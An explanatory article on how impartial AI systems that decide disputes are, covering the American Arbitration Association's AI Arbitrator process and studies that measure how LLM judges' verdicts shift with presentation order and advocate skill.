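# Impartiality of AI systems that decide disputes between parties

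## What impartiality requires and how an AI adjudicator works

An AI adjudicator is an AI system that reads both sides of a dispute and names a winner or drafts the decision. Like a human judge, it should decide on the merits, meaning the facts, evidence and rules that should settle the dispute. An irrelevant factor is a feature of the case or its presentation that should not affect the outcome under the governing rules. The factors at issue here are the order in which the two sides appear, the skill of each side's advocate (the person or model that argues for a party), sympathy for a party, the framing of the facts, the parties' identities, and who chose the system.

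### A dispute from filing to award

In an invented example, a contractor refits a café for $90,000. The owner withholds the last $18,000 because some floor tiles cracked and the work finished 24 days late, for which the agreed deduction is $500 a day. The contractor answers that the owner switched to a different tile by email halfway through, and that the new tiles took three weeks to arrive. Under the contract, a "written change order" extends the deadline. Most of the withheld money depends on whether the email counts as one.

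The two could take this to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US not-for-profit body founded in 1926. Arbitration is private adjudication in which the parties agree to accept the decision of a neutral third person. Courts will generally enforce that decision, called the award. In November 2025 the association opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that need only documents, without a hearing (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitral institution had used an AI tool in generating awards before.

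The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules*, in the version effective from 18 February 2026, set the timetable. The contractor files online and pays $2,500. The owner then has ten business days to agree. If the owner refuses, the contractor gets the fee back, and the case goes to the association's ordinary process if the contract calls for arbitration there. If the owner agrees, the contractor has ten business days to submit argument, exhibits and legal authority, the owner has ten to answer, and the contractor has ten more to reply. The claimant therefore goes first and, unless there is a counterclaim, last. Neither the AI Arbitrator nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions.

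Software then turns the file into text for a language model. In its simplest form, that text would contain instructions, the contract, the contractor's statement, the owner's statement and a request for a decision, in that order. The rules fix the order in which the parties file their statements, but not the order in which the model receives them. The real system is more elaborate. In the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, its chief information and innovation officer, Diana Didia, mentions carefully engineered prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, a podcast summary from the association, mentions a multi-agent design, in which several model processes divide up the work on pleadings, issues, evidence and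 law. The system uses OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a digest of an article in The Verge. The association and QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, trained the tool on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law-firm briefing.

Next, the parties check the system's summaries of their case. The system summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authority, and each side can correct the result. The system then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties comment on that too. Here the café owner might catch and correct an error that could decide the case, such as "the owner ordered new tiles on 3 May" when the email only asked for a price.

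The parties see much less of the remaining steps, which are listed on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. The system summarizes the key issues, and a human arbitrator reviews and edits the summaries. The system then analyzes those issues, the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis, and the system drafts a proposed award. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. The human arbitrator, whom the AI Arbitrator selects from the association's roster, can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback. After that, the arbitrator can correct arithmetic errors but cannot reopen the decision.

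The association says on its public page that a human always decides the case, but under its rules the parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator make "a preliminary decision". Didia distinguishes the tool from ordinary summarising software because it performs legal analysis and proposes outcomes. A system that drafts an award naming a winner is an AI adjudicator in the sense used here, even if a human signs the award. This definition leaves open how much the human corrects the draft before signing.

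### The record so far, and other services

There is little public evidence on how the AI Arbitrator performs. The association advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. The American Arbitration Association (2025) had already published those figures in an October information sheet, before the launch, and Akin Gump attributes them to trials. The association also projects that a case that would otherwise take 60 to 75 days will take 30 to 45, a cut of 40–50% that is hard to reconcile with the advertised 20–25%. The rules don't support the projection either, because the filing and award periods alone add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, if both sides use all their time and there is no counterclaim. The association must be assuming that parties will file early or counting from a later date.

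The tool had issued no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers keen on the idea but reluctant to be the first to use it. In May, Quinn Emanuel still described the tool as limited to construction cases, with other case types expected later in the year, although the February rules already apply to any two-party dispute on the platform.

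Speed and cost have no bearing on impartiality. In a February post, *AI Arbitrator* (2026), the association says it evaluates the system for potential bias, but the post contains no results. It would also be useful to know how often the human arbitrator confirms or overturns the machine's decision, a measure the law firm Travers Smith has suggested.

Other services differ mainly in how much they leave to a person. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, present Fortuna Arbitration's Arbitrus.ai, which automates the whole arbitration for a flat fee of $10,000. They ran it on 100 hypothetical cases, graded the opinions themselves, and counted no hallucinations (invented material), no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. This tested whether the opinions were complete and properly sourced, but an opinion could pass and still favour whichever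 party's submission the system read first.

The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses one party's submission to give that party a non-binding forecast for planning or settlement talks (American Arbitration Association, *The AAA AI Arbitrator*). As of February 2026, its competitor JAMS used AI only for transcription, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

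### Two old rules of fair procedure

Common-law lawyers sum up fair procedure in two Latin maxims. One, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, means that nobody may judge their own cause. It disqualifies a judge who has a stake in the outcome, whether or not the stake had any effect. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling that Lord Chancellor Cottenham had made in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it, although the Lords did not believe the shares had influenced him. The AAA's rules apply the same idea to the human arbitrator, who must disclose any financial or personal interest in the outcome and any past or present relationship with a party or its representatives, but they contain no matching duty for the AI Arbitrator. The company that built the language model has its own interests and might one day be a party, even though the model itself owns no shares.

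*Audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side") is the right of each party to be heard. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Peter Cane's list of what this right includes: presenting one's case, questioning witnesses, having a representative, and receiving a reasoned decision based only on material the parties could see and answer. The paper notes two justifications for the right. Modern lawyers mostly treat a hearing as something owed to each party, and the classical sources also held that a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to decide correctly.

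The AI Arbitrator does fairly well against Cane's list. Both sides file, the decision is based on what they filed, and the draft award includes brief reasons. Nobody questions witnesses, but both parties agreed to that. Each side can check the summaries to see whether the system has understood it, which few human arbitrators offer. If a party stays silent, the case goes ahead without it because it has still had its opportunity to take part. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026) update for January describes how the platform flags the gap for the arbitrator.

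The weakness is that the arbitrator receives an analysis that the parties never see and so cannot answer. Human arbitrators also keep their drafts private, but they write those drafts themselves. This analysis comes from outside, like a memo from an adviser.

### Impartiality, independence and accuracy

The association requires its human arbitrators to be both "impartial and independent". An arbitrator is impartial if their verdict does not favour a party for reasons outside the merits. They are independent if they have no ties to a party, such as money, family, past dealings or a hope of future appointments. An arbitrator who is the contractor's cousin lacks independence but may still weigh the email fairly. The law regulates ties because outsiders can see them, while bias is hard to prove.

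An AI system can have no connection to either party and still be partial. Gorer (2026) points out in *AI Arbitration* that if past awards consistently favoured certain contract clauses or industry practices, a system trained on them may reproduce the tendency. Such a system could, for example, lean towards contractors in every case it handled.

Accuracy, or whether the verdict is right, is distinct from impartiality and independence. Tossing a coin for the café's $18,000 would be impartial and independent, but it wouldn't show who should have the money. An adjudicator that always sides with contractors is biased, but its verdict is right whenever the contractor deserves to win.

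In hard cases, nobody can check whether a decision is accurate. Suttle and Lillis study appeals in which the judges disagreed. They reason that when competent experts split, there is no uncontroversial answer to compare a model's answer with. Whether the café email is a written change order may be a question of this kind. Impartiality can still be tested in these cases, because although reasonable arbitrators can differ over the email, nobody would defend an answer that depended on whose statement came first in the file.

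### Open to argument, but not to the better advocate

Suttle and Lillis argue that a decision-maker whose mind is already made up cannot give a fair hearing, so each party must have at least some chance of persuading the judge. But a judge who always agrees with the latest argument or the most convincing advocate is also bad. In their account, a judge has to answer the legal question, while a debate judge only has to say who argued better.

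Suppose the contractor hires a specialist, who finds an appeal decision that treated emails as written change orders. That should influence the adjudicator, because the law is part of the merits. If the specialist finds nothing and only writes more confidently than the owner, who has no lawyer, the confidence should make no difference. Good advocates usually both write better and find better arguments, so when the side with the better advocate wins, it may or may not have had the better case.

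Assessing an adjudicator's impartiality requires measuring its persuadability, which is how much its verdict on the same case depends on which advocate argued a side. The ideal level is above zero, because an adjudicator that scored zero would be ignoring the arguments, but nobody has established what that level is.

### What a language model does with the file

A language model is a program that calculates, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next fragment is. The fragments, known as tokens, are words or pieces of words. To produce a draft award, the software feeds in the case file, picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Write *x* for the file and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens of the award. At each step the model computes

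P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given the file and everything generated so far. The words that name the winner come out of this calculation like any others.

The symbol *x* stands for the whole file. This includes the contract and the dates, but also the contractor's name, the polish of the contractor's prose, the owner's remark about a second mortgage, and the order of the two statements. The model receives all of this together, with nothing separating the merits from the rest. Training teaches a model to give some parts of a text more weight than others, and a well-trained model may give the second mortgage almost none, but nothing in the calculation forces that weight to zero. Wording also affects the calculation. "Finished 24 days late" and "finished about three weeks after the target date" report nearly the same fact with different tokens, and different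 tokens give different probabilities. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it might change the result in a close case.

The order of the parties' statements affects how a model processes them. Most language models process text from left to right, so the internal representation of each word draws on the words before it and not on those after it. If the contractor's statement comes first, the model processes it without drawing on the owner's answer, then processes the owner's answer in light of the contractor's statement. Reversing the order reverses this asymmetry. The model has both statements available when it generates a verdict, so the winner need not change, and only experiments can establish whether it does.

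An AI adjudicator can also give different awards on different runs of the same file, because the software picks randomly among likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones, and setting it to zero removes most of the variation. Gandall and colleagues emphasize this predictability, and businesses that want to anticipate the outcome of a dispute may well value it. But it only means that identical text tends to produce the same award when run again. It doesn't show that the system is impartial, since one that always found for the first-named party would be perfectly predictable.

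## How to measure whether a verdict depends on irrelevant factors

A tester can check whether an irrelevant factor affects an AI adjudicator by running the same dispute twice, changing only that factor, and comparing the verdicts. For the café dispute, one file might put the contractor's statement first and the other the owner's. Another pair of files might differ only in whether the owner mentions a second mortgage.

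A tester can detect a wrong verdict without knowing who should win. Suppose the contractor wins when its statement comes first and loses when it comes second. The merits are the same in both files, so at least one of the verdicts must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes this reasoning by taking a rule that the correct answers to related questions must obey, then searching for answers that break it. In its tests of bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if that suspect had committed more crimes. Software engineers use the same approach, called metamorphic testing, for programs whose output they can't check directly.

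An order-swap test exposes the influence of order even where the law permits either result and neither verdict is necessarily wrong on its own. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because an adjudicator that always sides with contractors would pass every time.

The change also has to alter only the factor being tested. Swapping the order of the parties comes close to this because every word stays in the file, but the order can appear in more than one place. Suttle and Lillis reversed both the arguments and the names, because their prompt to the AI judges set out the two arguments and then asked which of two named parties should win. Deleting the mention of the second mortgage is less precise because it also shortens the owner's statement.

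Researchers can't run this test on a sitting judge, who would remember the case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) instead compares each judge's decisions in similar cases on whether to release a defendant on a personal bond. Most judges made the same decision in 60% to 80% of the comparisons. Some of the inconsistency may be justified, because similar cases still differ.

### Flip rate and position bias

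Suppose a tester runs *N* disputes in both orders. Let *a* be the number in which the first-presented side wins both times, and *b* the number in which the second-presented side does. In the other *N* − *a* − *b* disputes, the same party wins whatever the order. The winner changes in *a* + *b* disputes, so

flip rate = (*a* + *b*) / *N*.

Position bias depends on how many of the 2*N* verdicts go to whichever side came first. Each dispute counted in *a* adds two first-side wins, and each one counted in *b* adds none. A dispute with a constant winner adds exactly one, because that party goes first in one run and second in the other. The total is 2*a* + (*N* − *a* − *b*), or *N* + *a* − *b*. Dividing by 2*N* gives

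first side's share of wins = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*) / (2*N*).

Here are three invented adjudicators, each tested on 200 disputes. All of them have a flip rate of 30%.

| Adjudicator | *a* | *b* | Flip rate | First side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 30 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| Pure bias | 60 | 0 | 30% | 65% |
| Mixture | 40 | 20 | 30% | 55% |

The noisy adjudicator's verdict changes with the order of presentation in many disputes, but a party has no reason to prefer going first. When the biased adjudicator's verdict changes, it always favours the side presented first, so a rule that puts claimants first would favour claimants. Averaging several runs in the same order would reduce random noise but not this bias.

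A significance test should therefore compare *a* with *b*. If the adjudicator favours neither position, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that *a* + *b* tosses would split at least as unevenly as the flips did. For the mixture, 60 tosses would split 40 to 20 or more unevenly about 1.3% of the time, well under the usual 5% threshold. This is the exact McNemar test, which *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses to compare different AI judges on the same examples. The paper also corrects for the number of tests, which is sensible because a tester who checks 20 unbiased judges at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

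The 400 verdicts are not independent. Each of the 140 disputes with a constant winner contributes exactly one first-side win because the parties swap sides between its two verdicts, so these disputes carry no information about bias. Pooling all 400 verdicts and testing whether 220 first-side wins are more than chance would produce ignores this. It gives a p-value of about 5.1%, which narrowly misses the 5% threshold for detecting the bias.

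The p-values that Suttle and Lillis report for order are consistent with the pooled calculation, so they understate the evidence for an order effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget, the reported p-value is 0.057, which is not significant. Their percentages imply that 3 verdicts flipped towards the first side and 18 towards the second, and an exact test of that split gives a p-value of about 0.0015.

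*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses different names for the same quantities. It reports "position consistency", which is one minus the flip rate, and "preference fairness", which runs from −1 (always the first side) to 1 (always the second). The formula for preference fairness simplifies to *b* − *a* before rescaling.

AI judges differ widely in how their flips split between favoring the first position and favoring the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports results for models that compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown first in both orders once, and the summary shown second in both orders 794 times. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 38 and 68, which is much closer to the even split expected from noise but still too uneven to be chance alone.

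### Why identical runs are needed as a baseline

Even at temperature zero, a model can give different verdicts when asked the same question repeatedly. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had split. They had OpenAI's o1 model summarise each case under changed names, with three paragraphs of facts and one of argument for each side. They then asked three models who should win, running each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named each party at least once in the 20 runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%.

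These are 2024 models, and the questions were hard by design. Nobody outside the companies knows for certain why the answers varied, but one likely cause is that commercial models run on many servers, which may add numbers in slightly different orders and so get slightly different results. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. A party who reads a single well-argued award therefore can't tell that another run might have gone the other way.

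Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define stability as the share of runs that give the most common answer. If one party wins 14 of 20 runs, stability is 70%. They count a question as unstable if its stability is below 100%, so their percentages of unstable questions are too high to serve as a baseline for an order swap. A swap compares two runs, so the baseline should be the chance that two runs with identical input disagree. Twenty runs make 190 pairs. With a 14–6 split, 14 × 6 = 84 of those pairs disagree, or 44%. With a 19–1 split, only 10% disagree, but the question still counts as unstable.

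Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measures how often pairs of identical runs disagree. Four newer models judged chatbot answers at temperature zero, with ten runs for each comparison. The disagreement rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These averages understate disagreement in close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed between runs. Disputes that reach an adjudicator may often be close, so a baseline from easy cases would be too low.

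With a baseline, the tester can separate the effect of order from random variation. Let *f* be the contractor's chance of winning when its statement comes first, and *s* its chance when it comes second. One run in each order gives different winners with probability *f*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *f*). Two identical runs disagree with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*) in the first order and 2*s*(1 − *s*) in the second, and the baseline is the average of the two. Subtracting it leaves

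[*f*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *f*)] − [*f*(1 − *f*) + *s*(1 − *s*)] = (*f* − *s*)².

Suppose the contractor wins 70% of the time when it goes first (*f*) and 50% when it goes second (*s*). Swapping the order changes the winner 50% of the time, compared with a baseline of 46% when the same order is run again. The excess is only four percentage points, even though going first raises the contractor's win rate by 20 points. A small excess can therefore hide a large effect, so a tester who can do many runs should estimate *f* and *s* directly.

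The formula also shows why the flip rate and position bias should be reported together. Over many disputes, (*a* − *b*)/*N* estimates the average of *f* − *s*, and random disagreement cancels out because it adds equally to *a* and *b*. But if going first helps in some disputes and hurts in others, the average can be zero while order still changes many outcomes. The excess flip rate detects this because it depends on the square of *f* − *s*, which is never negative.

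The baseline can account for most of an apparent effect. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) measures how often a model's decisions changed when four different procedures re-decided the past cases it was shown. Between 21.6% and 30.4% of the decisions changed. But repeating the original procedure changed 14.7% of them, and only one of the four procedures clearly exceeded this baseline.

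As their baseline, Suttle and Lillis measured how often each judge gave its usual answer when it saw the facts and the legal question but no arguments, instead of repeating identical runs of the full file. The file without arguments may be easier or harder to decide than the full one, and the baseline must be converted to a rate of disagreement between pairs of runs before it can be compared with a flip rate. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so its answers could differ in 8% to 15% of pairs of identical runs, depending on how its other answers were spread across cases. Its flip rate after the order swap was 11%, which noise alone could explain. Most of the other judges flipped far more often.

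Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges and found that two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were consistent but biased. Both had repeat reliability above 0.95, but the share of their verdicts that favored the first side was more than ten percentage points from 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most consistent judge in Ayyagari's experiment, is also the judge that split 1 to 794 in *BayesJudge*.

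### Measuring persuadability

An order swap leaves the arguments alone. To measure persuadability, the tester keeps the case and changes who argues each side. Two advocates meet in *n* trials, with their sides assigned at random so that neither gets the stronger cases more often. If they win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the trials, Suttle and Lillis define

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / (2*n*).

If a specialist and a novice meet in 120 trials and the specialist wins 84, persuadability is (84 − 36)/240 = 0.20. This is how far the specialist's 70% win rate exceeds 50%. The maximum of 0.5 occurs when the same advocate always wins. With more than two advocates, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences in wins for all pairs and divide by twice the total number of trials. They also report the figure for the most unequal pair as a worst case.

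The score depends on the advocates as well as on the judge. Two equally good advocates would give a score near zero with any judge, so scores can be compared only between judges who read the same arguments.

A low score can also mean that the judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones. A judge that tossed a coin would give each advocate about half the wins, and so would one that always chose the first side, if the order were random. Neither would score exactly zero, because taking the absolute value makes any chance imbalance positive. With about 100 trials per pair, as in Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 on average. The lowest overall score they found was 0.08.

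Three further checks help tell a firm judge from a random one. A firm judge should lean towards the same party in a case whoever argues it, keep its verdict when the order changes, and not give way easily when it reads an argument for only one side. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest persuadability scores, but it changed its verdict in 58% of order swaps.

### Fifteen appeals, four advocates and twenty judges

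Suttle and Lillis used 15 split appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The American cases come from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. The others were the most recent split decisions of the Court of Appeal and the Irish Supreme Court. Models' legal knowledge is probably strongest for American law and weakest for Irish law, so the experimenters can see whether a judge's knowledge affects how easily arguments sway it.

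GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. It wrote five per side from the facts and the legal question alone, and five more after also reading a summary of the arguments from the real case. Each advocate wrote 300 arguments, for a total of 1,200. The second set helps separate content from style, because supplying the real arguments should narrow a weak advocate's gap with stronger ones if it loses by missing good points, but should make little difference if it loses by writing badly.

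Software built each of the 1,200 texts by picking a case at random, drawing one argument for each side from different advocates, and putting the two arguments in random order. All 20 judges received every text. The judges were large and small models, some with published weights, and most appeared in two versions that differed in how much they reasoned before answering. Each judge had to reason step by step, as a court in the relevant country would, and put the winner's name on the last line. This produced about 24,000 answers, of which the experimenters discarded 35 because they named no clear winner.

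The comparison between judges is fairly precise because there were many trials and every judge read the same material. But there were only 15 cases, and a judge that is steady on these may not be steady on others. In all 15, the facts were agreed and the judge had to decide a question of law, so the design doesn't test how an AI adjudicator handles conflicting evidence. This matters for the café dispute, which could turn on what the owner meant by an email.

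## Whether the side presented first or last gains an advantage

A judge has to read or hear one side before the other. The café's contractor files both first and last under the American Arbitration Association's rules, so a bias towards either the first or the last submission could help it. In experiments, swapping the order of the two sides sometimes changes an AI judge's verdict, and how often this happens depends heavily on the model.

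### Twenty AI judges with the order reversed

Suttle and Lillis had their 20 judges rehear every trial between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the advocates reversed. They chose this pairing because it had the widest gap in persuasiveness. Order has less influence when the gap is wide, so verdicts might flip more often with evenly matched advocates. Even so, the share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

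For most judges, random variation between runs explains only some of the verdict changes seen when the order is swapped. Based on its answers without arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget would disagree with itself in 3% to 6% of pairs of identical runs, but its verdict changed in 18% of the order swaps. For GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, the estimated disagreement between identical runs is 28% to 40%, still well below the rate at which its verdict changed after a swap.

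It is less clear which side benefits. In their text, Suttle and Lillis count eight judges with a significant position bias, three towards the first side and five towards the second. Only seven are significant in their table, because Gemini, which the text lists as favouring the first side, has a p-value of 0.743. Their test can also miss a real bias, because it pools verdicts that are not independent. The published percentages imply 116 disputes for most judges, which is enough information to calculate *a* and *b* and run the exact test instead. The counts and p-values below come from that calculation.

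| AI judge | Flip rate | First side won both (*a*) | Second side won both (*b*) | First side's share of wins | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 8 | 5 | 51% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11 | 9 | 51% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 18% | 3 | 18 | 44% | 0.0015 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 23% | 3 | 24 | 41% | below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24% | 22 | 6 | 57% | 0.004 |
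| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 35 | 32 | 51% | 0.81 |

Twelve of the 20 judges show a significant bias by the same calculation, four towards the side presented first and eight towards the side presented second. All four Claude configurations favour the second side. The p-values are probably too small, because the 116 disputes reuse 15 appeals. If something peculiar to one appeal makes a judge lean towards the second argument, that effect is counted about eight times. Two of the twelve results have p-values of about 0.04 and could easily be false positives.

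GPT-5-nano showed no lean towards the side presented first or last, but only because its decisions were so erratic. It changed its decision in 67 of 116 disputes when the order was swapped, which is not significantly more than the half expected from coin tosses.

### Models that compare two answers

Far more evidence comes from a simpler task that developers use to score chatbots, in which a model judges which of two answers to the same question is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found strong position bias in all the judges tested, most of which favoured the first answer. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer, while ChatGPT tended to favour the second.

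The best models have since become much less sensitive to order. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and compared how often the verdict changed with how often it changed when they resent the same prompt. Swapping changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than resending for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for GPT-4o, both older models. For five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was at most six per 100.

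Cheaper systems lag behind. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All eight had a position bias, and in the worst, swapping the order of the two sides changed 24 verdicts in 100 beyond the baseline. A service that handles thousands of small claims might be tempted to use such a model, because a typical 2026 language model costs 37 times as much per judgment.

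Small general-purpose models do even worse. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four models with at most about eight billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. On a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while reversing it changed between 19 and 47. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three small models gave inconsistent verdicts after reversal in 25% to 76% of 1,120 pairs.

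A flip rate above 50% is a sign that a model is following position. Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q*. It flips if it picks the first answer in both runs or the second answer in both, so

flip rate = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

The formula gives 50% when *q* is one half and rises towards 100% as *q* approaches zero or one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies it to a judge from Google's open Gemma family that flipped on 78.8% of pairs, which gives *q* ≈ 0.88. If the formula fits, the judge's verdict in a single run would depend mostly on which answer came first.

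Studies can reach very different results for the same model. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% for each of 21 judges. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 19 (Qwen 3 8B), and it was 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

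Much of the difference comes from how the models were tested. Soumik showed each model pairs of identical answers and let it call a tie, the obvious verdict for such pairs, but an adjudicator has to name a winner between two different cases. Norman and colleagues required more of a choice, but they switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so their figures may overstate those models' bias in normal use.

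Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only four points from an even split in the tests by Norman and colleagues, but in *BayesJudge*, when its decision changed with the order of the summaries, it almost always favored the second one. A developer's figure for position bias in chatbot answers is therefore weak evidence about construction disputes, even for the same model.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that Shi and colleagues found position bias to be strongest when the two answers are similar in quality. The results of Lukassen and colleagues fit this. Across most of their tests, which covered order and other irrelevant cues, 30% of verdicts flipped when a decision model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, but only 3% flipped when the probability was above 0.9.

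Most models also flip more often on harder questions. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the median flip rate rose from 9% on ordinary chatbot answers to 17% on a harder set with objectively correct answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder set. Parties tend to settle disputes with obvious outcomes, so an AI adjudicator is likely to receive a large share of close ones, and its average flip rate on easy comparisons will make it look more consistent than it is.

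### Causes inside the model

The way language models combine words partly explains why order matters. A model passes text through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the representation of every word with a weighted mix of that word and the words before it. Early words therefore influence later ones both directly and through the words in between.

If each word in a three-word text gives equal weight to itself and each earlier word, the third word's representation after one layer is one third each of words 1, 2 and 3. But the second word's representation is now half word 1, so the third word takes in more of word 1 when it draws on the second word again in the next layer. After two layers, the third word's representation is 11/18 word 1, 5/18 word 2 and 2/18 word 3.

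Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, in a simplified model, the first word's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Real models also encode the distance between words, which tends to weaken the links between distant words and so favours recent text. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds a third factor, the connections that carry each word's own representation forward from layer to layer. These three factors together often give the beginning and end of a text more influence than the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this theory's predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence of each word than those of simpler versions.

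Suttle and Lillis's prompt puts the facts first and the second argument near the end. If the end of the text has extra influence, that would help explain why eight of the twelve biased judges favoured the second side. But a model can draw heavily on an argument and still reject it. The architecture alone also cannot determine which side a model favours. By the same calculation as in the table, both versions of Qwen3-8B favoured the first side, while both versions of the larger Qwen3-32B favoured the second.

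Two of the decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are adaptations of Qwen3.8-27B. By the study's criterion, both adaptations had a position bias, but the original model had none when it wrote a short explanation before its verdict. The bias could come from the extra training, the missing explanation or the way software reads off the answer, and the experiment can't separate these.

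To show directly what causes position bias, researchers have to change the model and see whether its verdicts change. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, did this with open models by switching off a few attention heads, the small units that each carry out one part of the attention step. Switching off the heads they had linked to position cut the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads cut it by about 3%. Some of the bias therefore runs through parts of the network that researchers can find, but about half or more remained. Only someone with access to the model's internals can attempt this repair.

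### People who judge arguments

Speaking order can bias human judges just as strongly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people watched or read two sides argue and then chose the one they thought was correct. The experimenters balanced the speaking order so that it was unrelated to which side was correct. Over 369 judgments, people chose correctly 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

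If the two orders had been equally common, the first speaker would have won about 61% of the time. Mistral Small, the most lopsided AI judge in the trial by Suttle and Lillis, gave 65% of its verdicts to the second side. In the 72 human judgments where neither side's case included a deliberate appeal to a cognitive bias, accuracy was 75% when the correct side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. That puts the first speaker's share of wins above 70%, although the sample is small.

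The participants were judging debates for a study, which is quite different from presiding over a trial. The experiment also has no flip rate and only compares people who heard the correct side first with people who heard it second.

*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviewed experiments and court records and concluded that judges are mostly excellent decision-makers who err in some systematic ways. It also found no study that gives a usable estimate of how often politics, prejudice or other misjudgment skews cases. Nobody can therefore say whether an AI judge that changes its decision on 11% of hard appeals is more consistent than a court.

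Order could affect a person in several ways, only some of which apply to a model. A judge who hears the contractor first may settle on a view and then treat the owner's answer as a set of objections to it. Something similar could happen in an AI system that works in stages if it drafts a list of issues from the contractor's statement before it processes the owner's, because the contractor would then have framed the dispute. A judge may also remember the last speech best. A model keeps the whole file available, but different parts of a long text influence it unevenly, which could have a similar result.

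The order of cases within a day might also affect a human judge, who might be tired or hungry by late afternoon, or hesitate to grant a request after granting several in a row. Neither the time of day nor earlier decisions can affect a model that reads each case afresh. A service loses this protection if it puts several disputes into one conversation, lets the model keep notes between cases, or retrieves the model's recent awards as examples.

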